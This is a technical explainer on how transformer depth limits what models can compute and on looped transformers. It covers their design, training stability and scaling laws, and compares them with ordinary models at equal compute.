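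By the theorem, for any regular language, some transformer with a repeated block of 8 layers and 9 final layers can decide whether a string of any length n belongs to the language by running the block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). Its parameters don't change with n. If each length can have its own model, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. The proofs use an idealized form of attention that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly modified rescaling step that lets each layer ignore chosen parts of the vector.

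The other problem is graph connectivity, which asks whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. If a path of at most 8 steps leads from A to B, some point on it is within 4 steps of both. The model can therefore use its results for paths of one length to find all paths of twice that length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 17 initial layers, a block of 2 layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and one final layer can solve connectivity for any graph with n points. Some attention heads must be able to read later tokens as well as earlier ones. The input must also include n³ blank tokens as working space, which is a million tokens for a graph of 100 points.

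Extra width is a poor substitute for these extra layers. A fixed-depth model stays in TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with n and a program with very little memory can generate its weights for each n. If the conjectures hold, a fixed-depth model would therefore need its width to grow faster than any polynomial in n to make up for the missing layers.

The 2025 paper tests this with sequences of rearrangements of five objects, where the model has to give the combined rearrangement after every move. The authors trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest position at which accuracy was still at least 95%. They fitted two lines to the results:

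- at a width of 512, layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8, for 6 to 24 layers
- at 6 layers, length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7, for widths of 128 to 1,024

Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width added only about seven moves. By the standard formula, a model with 24 layers and a width of 512 has as many parameters as one with 6 layers and a width of 1,024. The fitted lines predict a limit of about 310 moves for the deeper model and about 30 for the wider one. Depth has a much larger advantage here than in any of the experiments on ordinary text, but the task was chosen because theory predicts that shallow models will struggle with it. The line for width was also fitted to only four widths.

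### When doubling does not work

Doubling works only if the model can prepare the longer jumps in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents this. Each box contains many numbers, and a separate key for each step determines which number to use. The keys come at the end of the text. In the usual kind of language model, each token can only use information from earlier tokens, so the model can't use the keys when it processes the boxes and can't work out the jumps in advance. It has to follow the chain one step at a time at the last token.

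The theorem doesn't depend on any conjecture. A transformer with L + 1 layers can compute a chain of L such steps with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. A transformer with L layers can compute the same chain only if the product of the number of heads, the width of each head and the number of bits per value exceeds n^(2^(−4L)). This bound holds when L is at most roughly log log n.

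This result does separate L layers from L + 1 layers, but it doesn't constrain transformers of practical size. For two layers and a million tokens, the product must exceed 1,000,000^(1/256), which is about 1.06. Every working transformer meets that requirement, which gets weaker with more layers.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved a different separation, also without relying on an unproven conjecture. The task is to recognize strings with a certain number of alternating blocks, such as "aabbba", which has three. For every k, a transformer with k + 1 layers can recognize strings with exactly k + 1 blocks, and no transformer with k layers can. The theorem applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision outside attention and whose parameters don't depend on the length of the string. A version with a different set of strings covers several common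 ways of encoding token positions.

For a slightly easier version of the task, theory predicts that five blocks need three layers. Trained models with one, two and three layers scored 11%, 51% and 100%. The match was weaker for longer chains. Ten layers should have been enough for twelve blocks, but a ten-layer model scored only 62%.

Needing one layer per block is very different from the doubling in the pointer example, perhaps because the theory behind this result describes a model that can count earlier tokens but cannot look up a token by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this idealized model cannot follow even one pointer, yet they trained small transformers that did so and kept working on longer texts. The block-counting theorem holds for the models it defines, but real transformers may sometimes have shortcuts that those models lack.

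Some problems may have no such shortcut for any architecture. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit family of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log n. Pointer following is not inherently serial by this definition, even though it looks like a step-by-step task. Computing the output of an arbitrary circuit is probably inherently serial, and so is predicting certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by simple local rules.

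The difference is how much information a shortcut has to contain. A pointer that jumps a thousand hops is still a single number. In a row of two-state cells where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, a cell's state after two steps depends on five cells. After 50 steps it can depend on 101, so a lookup table for that jump would need 2¹⁰¹ entries. Most theorists believe that inherently serial problems exist, but no one has proved it.

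The broader hypothesis is that progress on many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, requires more serial computation. One piece of evidence is that a control network for a simulated humanoid robot performed better with 8 layers and a width of 256 than with 4 layers and a width of 4,096. The argument for mathematics is weaker because it relies on the resemblance between school maths problems and the circuit problem. The circuit problem is hard only when circuits can grow without limit, and a school problem with a few dozen operations is far from that case.

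### From theorems to trained models

Under the theorems, a model fails if it gets even one input wrong, a much stricter standard than a benchmark score. Typical inputs can be far easier than the worst ones. Sanford and colleagues showed that finding the connected parts of a graph takes a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two points in the same part. Most points in a social network are only a few steps apart, so a shallow model could handle a large social network and still fail on a long chain with fewer points. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues accept that parallel methods may solve most practical cases of a serial problem, or find approximate answers that are good enough.

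Training may also fail to find suitable parameters even when a proof shows that they exist. To test this, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. TC⁰ allows 17 of the tasks, but its predictions matched the results of small trained transformers on only 10. For example, checking whether a string has an odd number of ones is in TC⁰, but the models couldn't learn even their training examples. Across the theories, predictions of failure were more reliable. Small models and large language models failed on both versions of graph connectivity, which TC⁰ excludes if the conjectures hold.

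In theory, four layers are enough to follow pointers for up to seven hops, but the 4-layer models in this study learned one hop and failed at two and three as texts grew to 256 tokens. Sanford's 4-layer models had managed four hops, possibly because Sanford's group trained each model on a mixture of hop counts and used shorter texts. Five large pretrained models, with written reasoning switched off, all fell short of the 90% threshold on a single hop at the largest size tested. A lack of layers almost certainly did not cause that failure.

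### Sixty layers against 120

A forecaster may want to use these theorems to find what a model with 120 layers can do that one with 60 cannot. The table uses the formulas above to give the largest problems that the published constructions can solve at each depth.

| Problem | 60 layers | 120 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Following pointers | 6 × 10¹⁷ hops | 7 × 10³⁵ hops |
| Regular languages | 8,192 symbols | 268 million symbols |
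| Graph connectivity | 2.1 million points | 2 × 10¹⁵ points |
| Pointers whose keys come last | 59 steps | 119 steps |

These figures guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but they are not limits, and a 60-layer model might do better with a different method. For pointers, the figures at both depths are far larger than any text could contain. The same is true of connectivity, because 32 layers are enough for about 100 points, and at that size the blank tokens would already fill a million-token text.

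Of the doubling problems, only regular languages are a case where the extra layers could matter at realistic lengths. The construction needs 85 layers for a million tokens, so a 60-layer model isn't guaranteed to track a changing state through a text that long. Extending the line fitted to trained models far beyond the 24 layers it covers gives limits of about 57,000 moves for 60 layers and 330 million for 120.

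When a problem has to be solved one step at a time, doubling the layers roughly doubles the number of steps a model can do in a forward pass. If that raises the limit from 60 steps to 120, it could make a visible difference on tasks that need between 60 and 120 steps, as long as the model learns the method in training and can't write the steps down. It would not help much with a task that needs 10,000 steps.

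None of these theorems justifies forecasting a capability jump solely because a model has 120 layers instead of 60. Both models have a fixed depth, so both remain within TC⁰, and none of the theorems identifies a task of practical length that 120 layers can solve but 60 provably cannot at realistic widths. The theoretical gain is clearer when the number of layers can grow with the input, which is possible after training in a looped transformer because it can repeat its layers more times, but not in an ordinary transformer.

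## How does a looped transformer work?

A looped transformer gains depth without extra parameters, but it must be designed and trained to make use of the repeated passes.

### One forward pass

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide a transformer into opening layers, a shared block and closing layers. A forward pass has four steps:

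- e = P(x). The opening layers P turn the text x into one vector per token.
- s₀ = random noise. Each token also gets a second vector, its hidden state, which starts as random numbers.
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r. The shared block R updates the hidden state r times.
- p = C(sᵣ). The closing layers C turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

Each pass through R begins with a small learned matrix called an adapter. It combines e and the current state, which together are twice the model's width, into a single vector of the model's width. That vector then goes through R's layers.

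The block needs e on every pass for the same reason that gradient descent needs its data at every step. Gradient descent minimizes a function by repeatedly improving a guess, and the guess alone doesn't determine which direction is an improvement. The random start encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins.

The largest model in the study, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, four shared layers and two closing layers. When the shared layers run 32 times, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and the forward pass needs about as much compute as one through an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

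### Parameters, compute and depth

Geiping's group also trained small models with one opening layer, four shared layers, one closing layer and a width of 1,024. By the standard formula, each layer has 12 × 1,024², or 12.6 million, parameters, and the adapter has 2 × 1,024², or 2.1 million. The shared block, including the adapter, therefore has 52.4 million parameters. The opening and closing layers together have 25.2 million, not counting the table that converts tokens into vectors.

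At two operations for each use of a parameter, a forward pass takes 2 × (25.2 + 52.4 × r) million operations per token.

| Passes (r) | Stored parameters | Effective depth | Operations per token, forward pass | Operations per token, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6 million | 6 | 0.16 billion | 0.47 billion |
| 4 | 77.6 million | 18 | 0.47 billion | 1.41 billion |
| 16 | 77.6 million | 66 | 1.73 billion | 3.51 billion |

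Going from 1 pass to 16 multiplies both the effective depth and the forward compute by 11. An ordinary model with 66 layers of the same width would need almost the same compute, but it would store 830 million parameters. Looping therefore saves parameter memory, but each extra layer of depth needs about as much compute as it would in an ordinary model.

More passes also make the model slower, because they have to run in order. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a test in which Huginn produced 726 tokens per second with 8 passes, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32.

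Looping can also increase the memory needed for long texts. In attention, every token produces a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which they read. Software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A looped block normally produces new keys and values on every pass, so, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, the block's cache grows in proportion to the number of passes. Huginn can reuse the same cache space for several passes with little loss of quality. The developers of the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B also tried sharing the cache, but found that this reduced the benefit of looping. One possible reason is that Nanbeige always uses two passes, since *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) found that cache sharing fails in models trained with a fixed number of passes.

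### The loop stays within one token

The loop runs over layers within each forward pass. After r passes through the loop, the software picks a token as usual, and the next forward pass starts from fresh random noise rather than the previous token's final hidden state. An older recurrent neural network, by contrast, carries a hidden state along the text from word to word.

Tokens still exchange information through attention, as in any transformer. On its third pass, a token normally reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on their third pass. Its first pass can't use the result of an earlier token's last pass, except through the token that the software picked from that result. So 16 passes for each of 100 tokens don't add up to a hidden chain of 1,600 passes.

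Geiping and colleagues tested an option that starts each token from the previous token's final state. It saved one or two passes on average, but it isn't part of the standard design. Other architectures are built to pass hidden states between tokens, and their serial depth needs a separate calculation.

### Training with a random number of passes

A model trained with exactly 32 passes might work badly with 8 or 64. Geiping's group therefore picked the number of passes at random for each small batch of training text. The average was about 32, and their formula puts roughly 95% of draws between 10 and 80. They calculated the loss only from the output after the last pass, so the earlier states didn't have to give usable predictions.

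Training on 80 passes through the block would normally take a lot of memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer on every pass. Huginn's developers backpropagated through only the last eight passes, so memory use stops growing once the number of passes, r, exceeds eight. The opening layers still learn, because their output enters the block on every pass.

This truncation also saves compute, because the earlier passes skip the four backward operations per parameter. The small model with 16 passes needs 3.51 billion operations per training token instead of 5.18 billion.

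Ma argues that truncation works because the state approaches a fixed point, a value that another pass would leave unchanged. How the state got there matters less as it nears that point.

### Learning when to stop

Some tokens need fewer passes than others, and Huginn can stop early on them without special training. After each pass, the software compares the next-token probabilities with those from the previous pass and stops when they barely differ. On a broad knowledge test, questions about moral scenarios took about 3.5 more passes on average than those about high-school mathematics, so the rule doesn't simply give more passes to problems that involve calculation.

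Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models to vary the number of passes they make through their layers. Each model runs its whole stack of layers up to four times. After each pass, a small component called an exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped. The user sets a threshold, and the model takes its output from the first pass at which the total probability of having stopped reaches that threshold.

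If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes, the probability of stopping at the second pass is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. The same method gives the probabilities of stopping at the other passes.

| Pass | Gate | Probability of stopping here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 | none | 0.16 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model uses the output of the second pass. With a threshold of 0.8, it uses the third.

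During pretraining, Ouro makes a prediction after every pass, and the training loss is the average of the four losses, weighted by the probability of stopping at each pass. Training on this average alone would push the model toward always using four passes, because later passes usually have lower loss and the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more training and improve further, which increases their weight again. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add a term that rewards spreading the probability over several passes. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue when another pass would lower a token's loss by more than about 0.005.

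The gate doesn't necessarily save compute in practice. Le and colleagues cite an examination of Ouro's released code, which found that the code runs all the passes before selecting an output.

Early stopping also leaves gaps in the key-value cache. If one token stops after two passes, there is no fourth-pass entry for a later token to attend to. Huginn uses the stopped token's most recent entry instead, while another design, Mixture-of-Recursions, can leave the stopped token out of attention on that pass.

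### Keeping the loop stable

A small flaw in an update can grow large when the model repeats the update 32 times. Geiping's group had two failed runs before the one that produced Huginn. In the first, every pass made the tokens' hidden states more alike, until they were identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. Extra rescaling steps inside each layer and a lower learning rate solved both problems.

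Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, looked for the cause of a third failure, in which the hidden state grows without limit. They write the update as

sᵢ₊₁ = A × sᵢ + B × e + F(sᵢ, e)

where A and B are matrices and F is the contribution of the attention and feed-forward parts. A controls how much of the old state carries over, and B controls how much of the input enters.

Dropping F and treating the other terms as single numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose B × e is 1 and the state starts at 0.

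- If A is 0.5, the state goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.
- If A is 1, the state grows by 1 on every pass and never settles.
- If A is 1.1, the state reaches about 201 after 32 passes.

When A is 0.5, the state approaches 2 from any starting value, so a random start does no harm. Without B × e, the state would shrink toward zero and lose all information about the text, which is another reason to feed in the input on every pass.

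In the same example, training can safely ignore the early passes if A is small enough. In a long loop, the passes before the last eight contribute only 0.4% of the gradient for B when A is 0.5, but 43% when A is 0.9.

For a matrix, the equivalent condition is that every eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in a particular direction, is below 1 in size. Earlier designs didn't guarantee this. Simply adding e to the state sets the factor to exactly 1, and Huginn's adapter can learn any value. In experiments by Prairie and colleagues, the largest learned factor was below 1 in the runs that converged and 1 or more in those that diverged.

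Parcae makes values of 1 or more impossible. It gives each number in the state its own factor,

A = exp(−Δ × exp(a))

where training adjusts a and the positive step size Δ. The exponent is always negative, so the factor always lies between 0 and 1. A standard looped model converged only at the lowest of five learning rates, and one with extra rescaling converged at the lowest two. Parcae converged at all five.

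The constraint doesn't guarantee stability by itself, because the argument for stability leaves out F. Long runs still had sudden jumps in loss until the team also rescaled e. A 140-million-parameter model with only the constraint had a loss of 2.97 with eight passes but 8.99 with one. When the team drew a separate number of passes for each text instead of using the same number for the whole batch, the one-pass loss fell to 3.38 and the eight-pass loss barely changed.

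He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Beyond Twice*, connect the growing state to the curse of depth, since every pass adds more updates to the same running sum. They shrink the updates and feed in the input on every pass. In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward parts. They find that the router keeps choosing the same parts on every pass, so they give each pass its own router.

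### Converting an existing model

Developers can also add a loop to an already trained model. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three small open models, including TinyLlama. Of TinyLlama's 22 layers, they kept the first four as the opening, removed the next six, used the following eight as the shared block and kept the last four as the closing. This is possible because every layer adds its update to the same vector, so a later layer's output is a usable input for an earlier one.

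The converted model needs more training to recover from the missing layers and learn to use the loop. McLeish and colleagues began with few passes through the loop and gradually raised the average number, which used less compute than starting with many. They first trained the TinyLlama version on 26 billion tokens of general text, a stage they call healing, and then on a mixture that included mathematics. Healing raised its score on a set of science questions from 32.7% to 37.7%.

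After both stages, the converted model solved 26.5% of a set of school maths problems with one pass and 51.2% with 32 passes. The original TinyLlama, given the same extra training, solved 45.2%. The converted model had 27% fewer parameters in its layers, but with 32 passes each token went through 264 layers instead of 22, which gave it a large advantage in compute per token.

Whether converting a pretrained model into a looped one is better than training from scratch probably depends on the amount of training. In a test with Llama layers, the converted model stayed ahead of a randomly initialized one for all 120 billion training tokens, and McLeish and colleagues estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion to catch up. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that training from scratch worked significantly better, but its developers were preparing a run of 28 trillion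 tokens. Conversion matters to forecasters because it lets a developer add depth without waiting for a new pretraining run.

### From the Universal Transformer to open-weight models

The idea dates from 2018, when the Universal Transformer repeated a single layer and let each token stop after a different number of steps. According to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), the Universal Transformer's training averaged the results of all the steps, weighted by the probability of stopping at each, and added a penalty for taking more steps. ALBERT, a language model from 2020, also shared parameters between layers but used a fixed depth.

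Huginn repeated several layers instead of one and put separate layers before and after them. Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, added a router that sets how many passes each token gets. In one version, the router sets each token's number of passes at the start. In the other, it selects which tokens continue after each pass is finished. Ouro looped the whole stack and trained the exit gate during pretraining. It was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn.

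Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs its whole stack exactly twice instead of a flexible number of times. Its developers found that more passes added little and made training slower and less stable. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers three times. The loop covers 12 of the model's 24 layers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

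| Model | What repeats | Number of passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (2018) | One layer | Varies by token | Varies |
| Huginn (2025) | 4 of 8 layers | Chosen by the user | 132 with 32 passes |
| Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | A shared block | Set by a router for each token | Varies |
| Ouro 2.6B (2025) | All 48 layers | Up to 4 | Up to 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | All 22 layers | 2 | 44 |
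| Inkling 2 Mini (2026) | 12 of 24 layers | 3 | 48 |

The two 2026 models are small and use loops to get more from few parameters. Both have fewer layers than Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, even when looped layers are counted once per pass.

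## How much is an extra loop worth at equal compute?

Dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters, perform worse with looping than without it at the same training compute. Repeating a block helps, but less than using the same compute for new layers. Looped mixture-of-experts models can outperform unlooped ones at equal compute, usually with two passes through the repeated block.

Many of the best-known results for looped models compare them with ordinary models that store the same number of parameters. The looped model then gets several times as much compute, so these results don't show how much an extra loop is worth at equal compute. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that Ouro 2.6B, which makes four passes, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

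### Equal depth, fewer parameters

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) keeps the effective depth fixed at 20 layers. The ordinary model has 20 different layers. Each looped model has two opening layers, two closing layers and a shared block that supplies the other 16. The shared block is 8 layers run twice, 4 layers run four times or 2 layers run eight times.

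At a given width, all four designs need almost the same compute per token. The adapter that feeds the input into each pass adds at most 7%. But the looped models store only 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters as the ordinary model, so any gap in loss is mostly due to sharing parameters.

The team trained 116 models at six compute budgets, from 4.6 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ operations, and tried several widths at each budget. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that the same value suited every design. At every budget, the best ordinary model had a lower loss than the best looped models. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

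The gap could have closed in larger models, so the team also trained an ordinary model and a four-pass model with about 4 × 10²⁰ operations each, roughly 20 times the largest budget in the main experiment. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, a gap within the range found for the smaller models.

### Effective parameters

To put a value on each pass, Schwethelm and colleagues changed the parameter term in Hoffmann's loss formula:

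L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, r is the number of passes and D is the number of training tokens. The sum in brackets is the model's effective parameter count, the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens.

The exponent φ measures how much repetition is worth. Running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and the repeats would add nothing if it were 0. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Repeating the experiment with 18 and 24 effective layers and pooling all the runs gave 0.47.

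For example, take an ordinary model with 20 layers of 50 million parameters each, or 1 billion in total. The four-pass version has four layers that run once, with 200 million parameters, and four shared layers with another 200 million. The adapter brings the total to about 410 million. Since 4^0.46 is 1.89, the effective parameters, ignoring the adapter, are

200 million + 1.89 × 200 million ≈ 580 million

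Each token still goes through 20 layers, so training takes about as much compute as it does for the ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. The same calculation for the other designs gives the following.

| Passes | Stored parameters | Effective parameters | Training cost equals an ordinary model of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 2 | 610 million | 750 million | About 1 billion |
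| 4 | 410 million | 580 million | About 1 billion |
| 8 | 310 million | 460 million | About 1 billion |

The exponent also depends on how developers build and train the loop. One variant used hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the hidden state and mix them between passes. This raised φ from 0.45 to 0.65 on the four smaller budgets, and the two-pass model matched or beat the ordinary one at some of those budgets. However, the ordinary model didn't have hyperconnections, which might have improved it too.

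In another variant, training backpropagated through only half of the passes. This saved about 30% of the compute per token, which the team used for more training text. The extra text lowered the loss, but each pass became less useful, and φ fell to 0.38. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) accounts for this by making the value of looping depend on both the total number of passes and the number that training backpropagates through.

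### Opposite errors in two kinds of forecast

The 410-million-parameter model performs like an ordinary model of 580 million parameters. A forecaster who knows how many tokens it was trained on, and treats it as an ordinary model with the same parameter count, will therefore predict too high a loss. If the forecaster goes by training compute instead, they will treat it as an ordinary model of 1 billion parameters and predict too low a loss.

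Hoffmann's original formula gives a rough estimate of these errors. Its parameter term is 0.479 for 410 million parameters, 0.426 for 580 million and 0.354 for 1 billion, so the forecast from parameters is about 0.05 nats too high and the forecast from compute is about 0.07 nats too low.

The second error is equivalent to about four months of growth in training compute, if that compute grows fivefold a year. An ordinary model with 580 million parameters would need 58% of the compute to reach the same loss on the same text, so the looped model uses about 1.7 times as much. In a forecast that multiplies compute by an algorithmic factor, switching to this design would lower the factor.

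A forecaster could fix both errors by using effective parameters in the loss formula, but would need to know the number of passes, which layers repeat, and an exponent measured for a similar training method. Even a correct loss forecast could miss gains in reasoning that loss does not show.

### Do the gains level off?

In *Parcae*, Prairie and colleagues instead kept the number of stored parameters fixed and studied how to divide extra compute between more passes and more training text. Under their scaling law, both should grow, with the best number of passes rising as C^0.40 and the number of tokens as C^0.78, where C is training compute. With ten times more compute, the best split would use about 2.5 times as many passes and 6 times as many tokens.

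For a model with 140 million parameters, the best average number of passes rose from 2 at 10¹⁸ operations to 10 at 6.4 × 10¹⁹. At the larger budget, the looped model scored 16.2 on the Core benchmark collection, compared with 15.0 for a version without loops that used the same compute to train on more text. At the smallest budget, the version without loops scored slightly higher.

These results are compatible with those of Schwethelm's group, because the Parcae comparison excludes larger models. Looping may be the best use of extra compute for a developer who has to fit a model into a phone's memory, but one with plenty of memory can add new layers instead.

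Parcae's formula counts the shared block once for every pass, as if φ were 1. It still predicted the loss of held-out models with 140 million and 370 million parameters to within about 1.3%. Within a single model size, a lower exponent on the whole parameter term can probably make up for each additional pass adding less. This is harder when one formula has to fit many sizes and numbers of passes.

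In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) tested three formulas for the effective parameters that looping adds. They fitted each formula to dense models with up to 8 passes, then used it to predict the loss of models with 16 passes. The last column shows the root-mean-square error of those predictions.

| Formula | Effective parameters added by looping | Limit | Error at 16 passes |
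|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in Parcae | (r − 1) × N_rec | None | 0.257 |
| Power law, as in Schwethelm's work | (r^φ − 1) × N_rec | None | 0.031 |
| Bounded | κ₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/κ₂)) × N_rec | κ₁ × N_rec | 0.009 |

The linear formula's error is about twice the difference in loss that Hoffmann's formula predicts between models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Both the linear formula and the power law overestimated the benefit of going from 8 passes to 16, while the bounded formula captured how the loss flattened out.

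In the bounded formula, κ₁ sets the maximum gain from looping and κ₂ sets how quickly the model approaches it. The fitted values for dense models are 0.37 and 1.40, so looping can never add the equivalent of more than 37% of the shared block's parameters. Two passes give about half of that maximum gain, four give 88% and eight give 99%. Going from 8 passes to 16 would nearly double the compute a mostly looped model uses and barely improve its loss.

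These values are much less favourable to looping than Schwethelm's. They would give the four-pass model in the example above about 465 million effective parameters instead of 580 million. Different training conditions may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained on 100 billion to 500 billion tokens and repeated blocks of 16 to 28 layers, while Schwethelm's main experiment used fewer than 8 billion tokens and repeated blocks of 2 to 8 layers. Schwethelm's group also describes its power law as a local approximation that leaves out any ceiling.

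The ceiling is higher in mixture-of-experts models, possibly because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. In the fitted formula, κ₁ and κ₂ both grow as the share of parameters that each token uses falls. Both roughly double when each token uses one-eighth of the parameters. Looping can then add the equivalent of at most 73% of the parameters that a token uses in the shared block, and the gains continue for more passes.

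A developer can't avoid these limits by training with a few passes and running many more afterwards. Prairie's group tested models with up to twice the average number of passes used in training, and the models stopped improving near that average.

### Mixture-of-experts models can come out ahead

*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models at equal compute. Among both dense and mixture-of-experts models, looped ones scaled worse than ordinary ones. Looped mixture-of-experts models still scaled better than ordinary dense models.

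The looped models in that comparison also had fewer stored parameters, which could explain why they did worse. *SMELT* (2026) removes this disadvantage by matching the compute per token, the total number of parameters and the size of the key-value cache. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so *SMELT* reduces its width to 1,056 to offset the extra compute, then raises the number of experts to 288 to restore the parameters this removes. It also adjusts the attention heads to keep the cache nearly the same size.

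With this matching, two passes gave the lowest loss. In a smaller test of the number of passes, the ordinary model's loss was 1.945, and the looped models had losses of 1.926 with two passes, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Each extra pass required a narrower model, and with three or four passes instead of two, the reduced width raised the loss by more than the extra passes lowered it.

The researchers then trained pairs of models in four sizes, the largest with 54 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. They used separate scaling laws for the two designs to estimate that looping saved 7% to 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations and 15% to 18% at 10²¹. The saving may keep growing, but their estimate for 10²² operations lies outside the range of the data. For two of the three levels of sparsity, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from zero to about 50%.

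Needing 18% less compute is equivalent to having 1.22 times as much, or about six weeks of growth at the fivefold annual trend. A compute-based forecast that ignored looping would slightly underestimate such a model, whereas it overestimates dense models.

He et al. got more from looping with a recipe that uses smaller updates and a separate router for each pass. At nearly equal compute, their 700-million-parameter model did best with five passes. Its perplexity fell from 18.36 to 16.54, a drop in loss of about 0.10 nats, but its average benchmark accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Some of the gain may not come from looping, because the recipe also carries earlier attention outputs forward, which might help an ordinary model too.

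### What Loopie's advantage rests on

*Loop the Loopies!* compares an ordinary model with Loopie, a model that runs every layer twice. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token, while the ordinary model has 30 billion and uses 3 billion. Gao and colleagues trained both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower than the ordinary model's until about 600 billion tokens, and higher from then on.

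They call this comparison compute-matched, but what they matched was training time on the same hardware. By their own estimate, Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. It manages this in the same time because looping saves memory:

1. The designers start with the ordinary model's 48 layers, keep 24 and run each one twice. The arithmetic stays about the same, but training has to store only half as many intermediate results.
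2. They use the free memory to process twice as many texts at once on each chip, which keeps the chip busier and shortens each training step.
3. They spend the time saved on a larger model, with 27 stored layers instead of 24 and a width of 2,304 instead of 2,048.

Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next, so the software can treat both runs as one unit when it stores intermediate results. In a smaller Loopie model, this order also gave better benchmark scores than repeating the whole stack, but only after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

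Schwethelm's exponent gives a rough check on how much the extra arithmetic matters. Running every layer twice doubles the compute but multiplies the effective parameters by only 2^0.46, or 1.38, so each unit of compute is worth 69% as much. Multiplying 0.69 by 1.42, the factor for the extra arithmetic, gives 0.98, which is almost exactly break-even. The exponent comes from small dense models, so a mixture-of-experts model could plausibly do a little better, as Loopie did, though Loopie might well have lost without the extra arithmetic.

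Loopie is therefore an improvement for a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but it is much weaker evidence that looping gets more out of each operation. Loopie used 42% more operations, so a forecaster who counts operations would already expect it to perform better. The saving also depends on hardware and software, since an ordinary model might benefit less from larger batches on chips with more spare memory.

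The advantage held in four smaller pairs, with ordinary models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters. But Gao's group stopped at two passes because further passes added much less. They also compared looped models with models that ran through just as many layers without repeating any, and the looped models fell further behind as the number of passes increased.

### The largest tests

Loopie's comparison is the largest by compute, at about 1.4 × 10²² operations for the ordinary model and 2 × 10²² for Loopie under the standard formula. The largest by stored parameters is SMELT's pair with 54 billion.

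Chen and colleagues also compared two mixture-of-experts models at about 1.5 × 10²² operations each. The looped one had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 3 trillion tokens, while the ordinary one had 2.9 billion and trained on about 6 trillion. With five passes, the looped model averaged 46.9 on 14 benchmarks, against 50.2 for the ordinary model. It did about as well on the two reasoning tests but much worse on factual knowledge. It also needed 1.8 times as much compute per token to run.

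| Study | Training operations in its largest comparison | Looped model's stored parameters | Passes | Result for the looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁰ | 464 million | 4 | Higher loss |
| *SMELT* | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 54 billion | 2 | Lower loss |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.3 billion | Up to 5 | Lower benchmark average |
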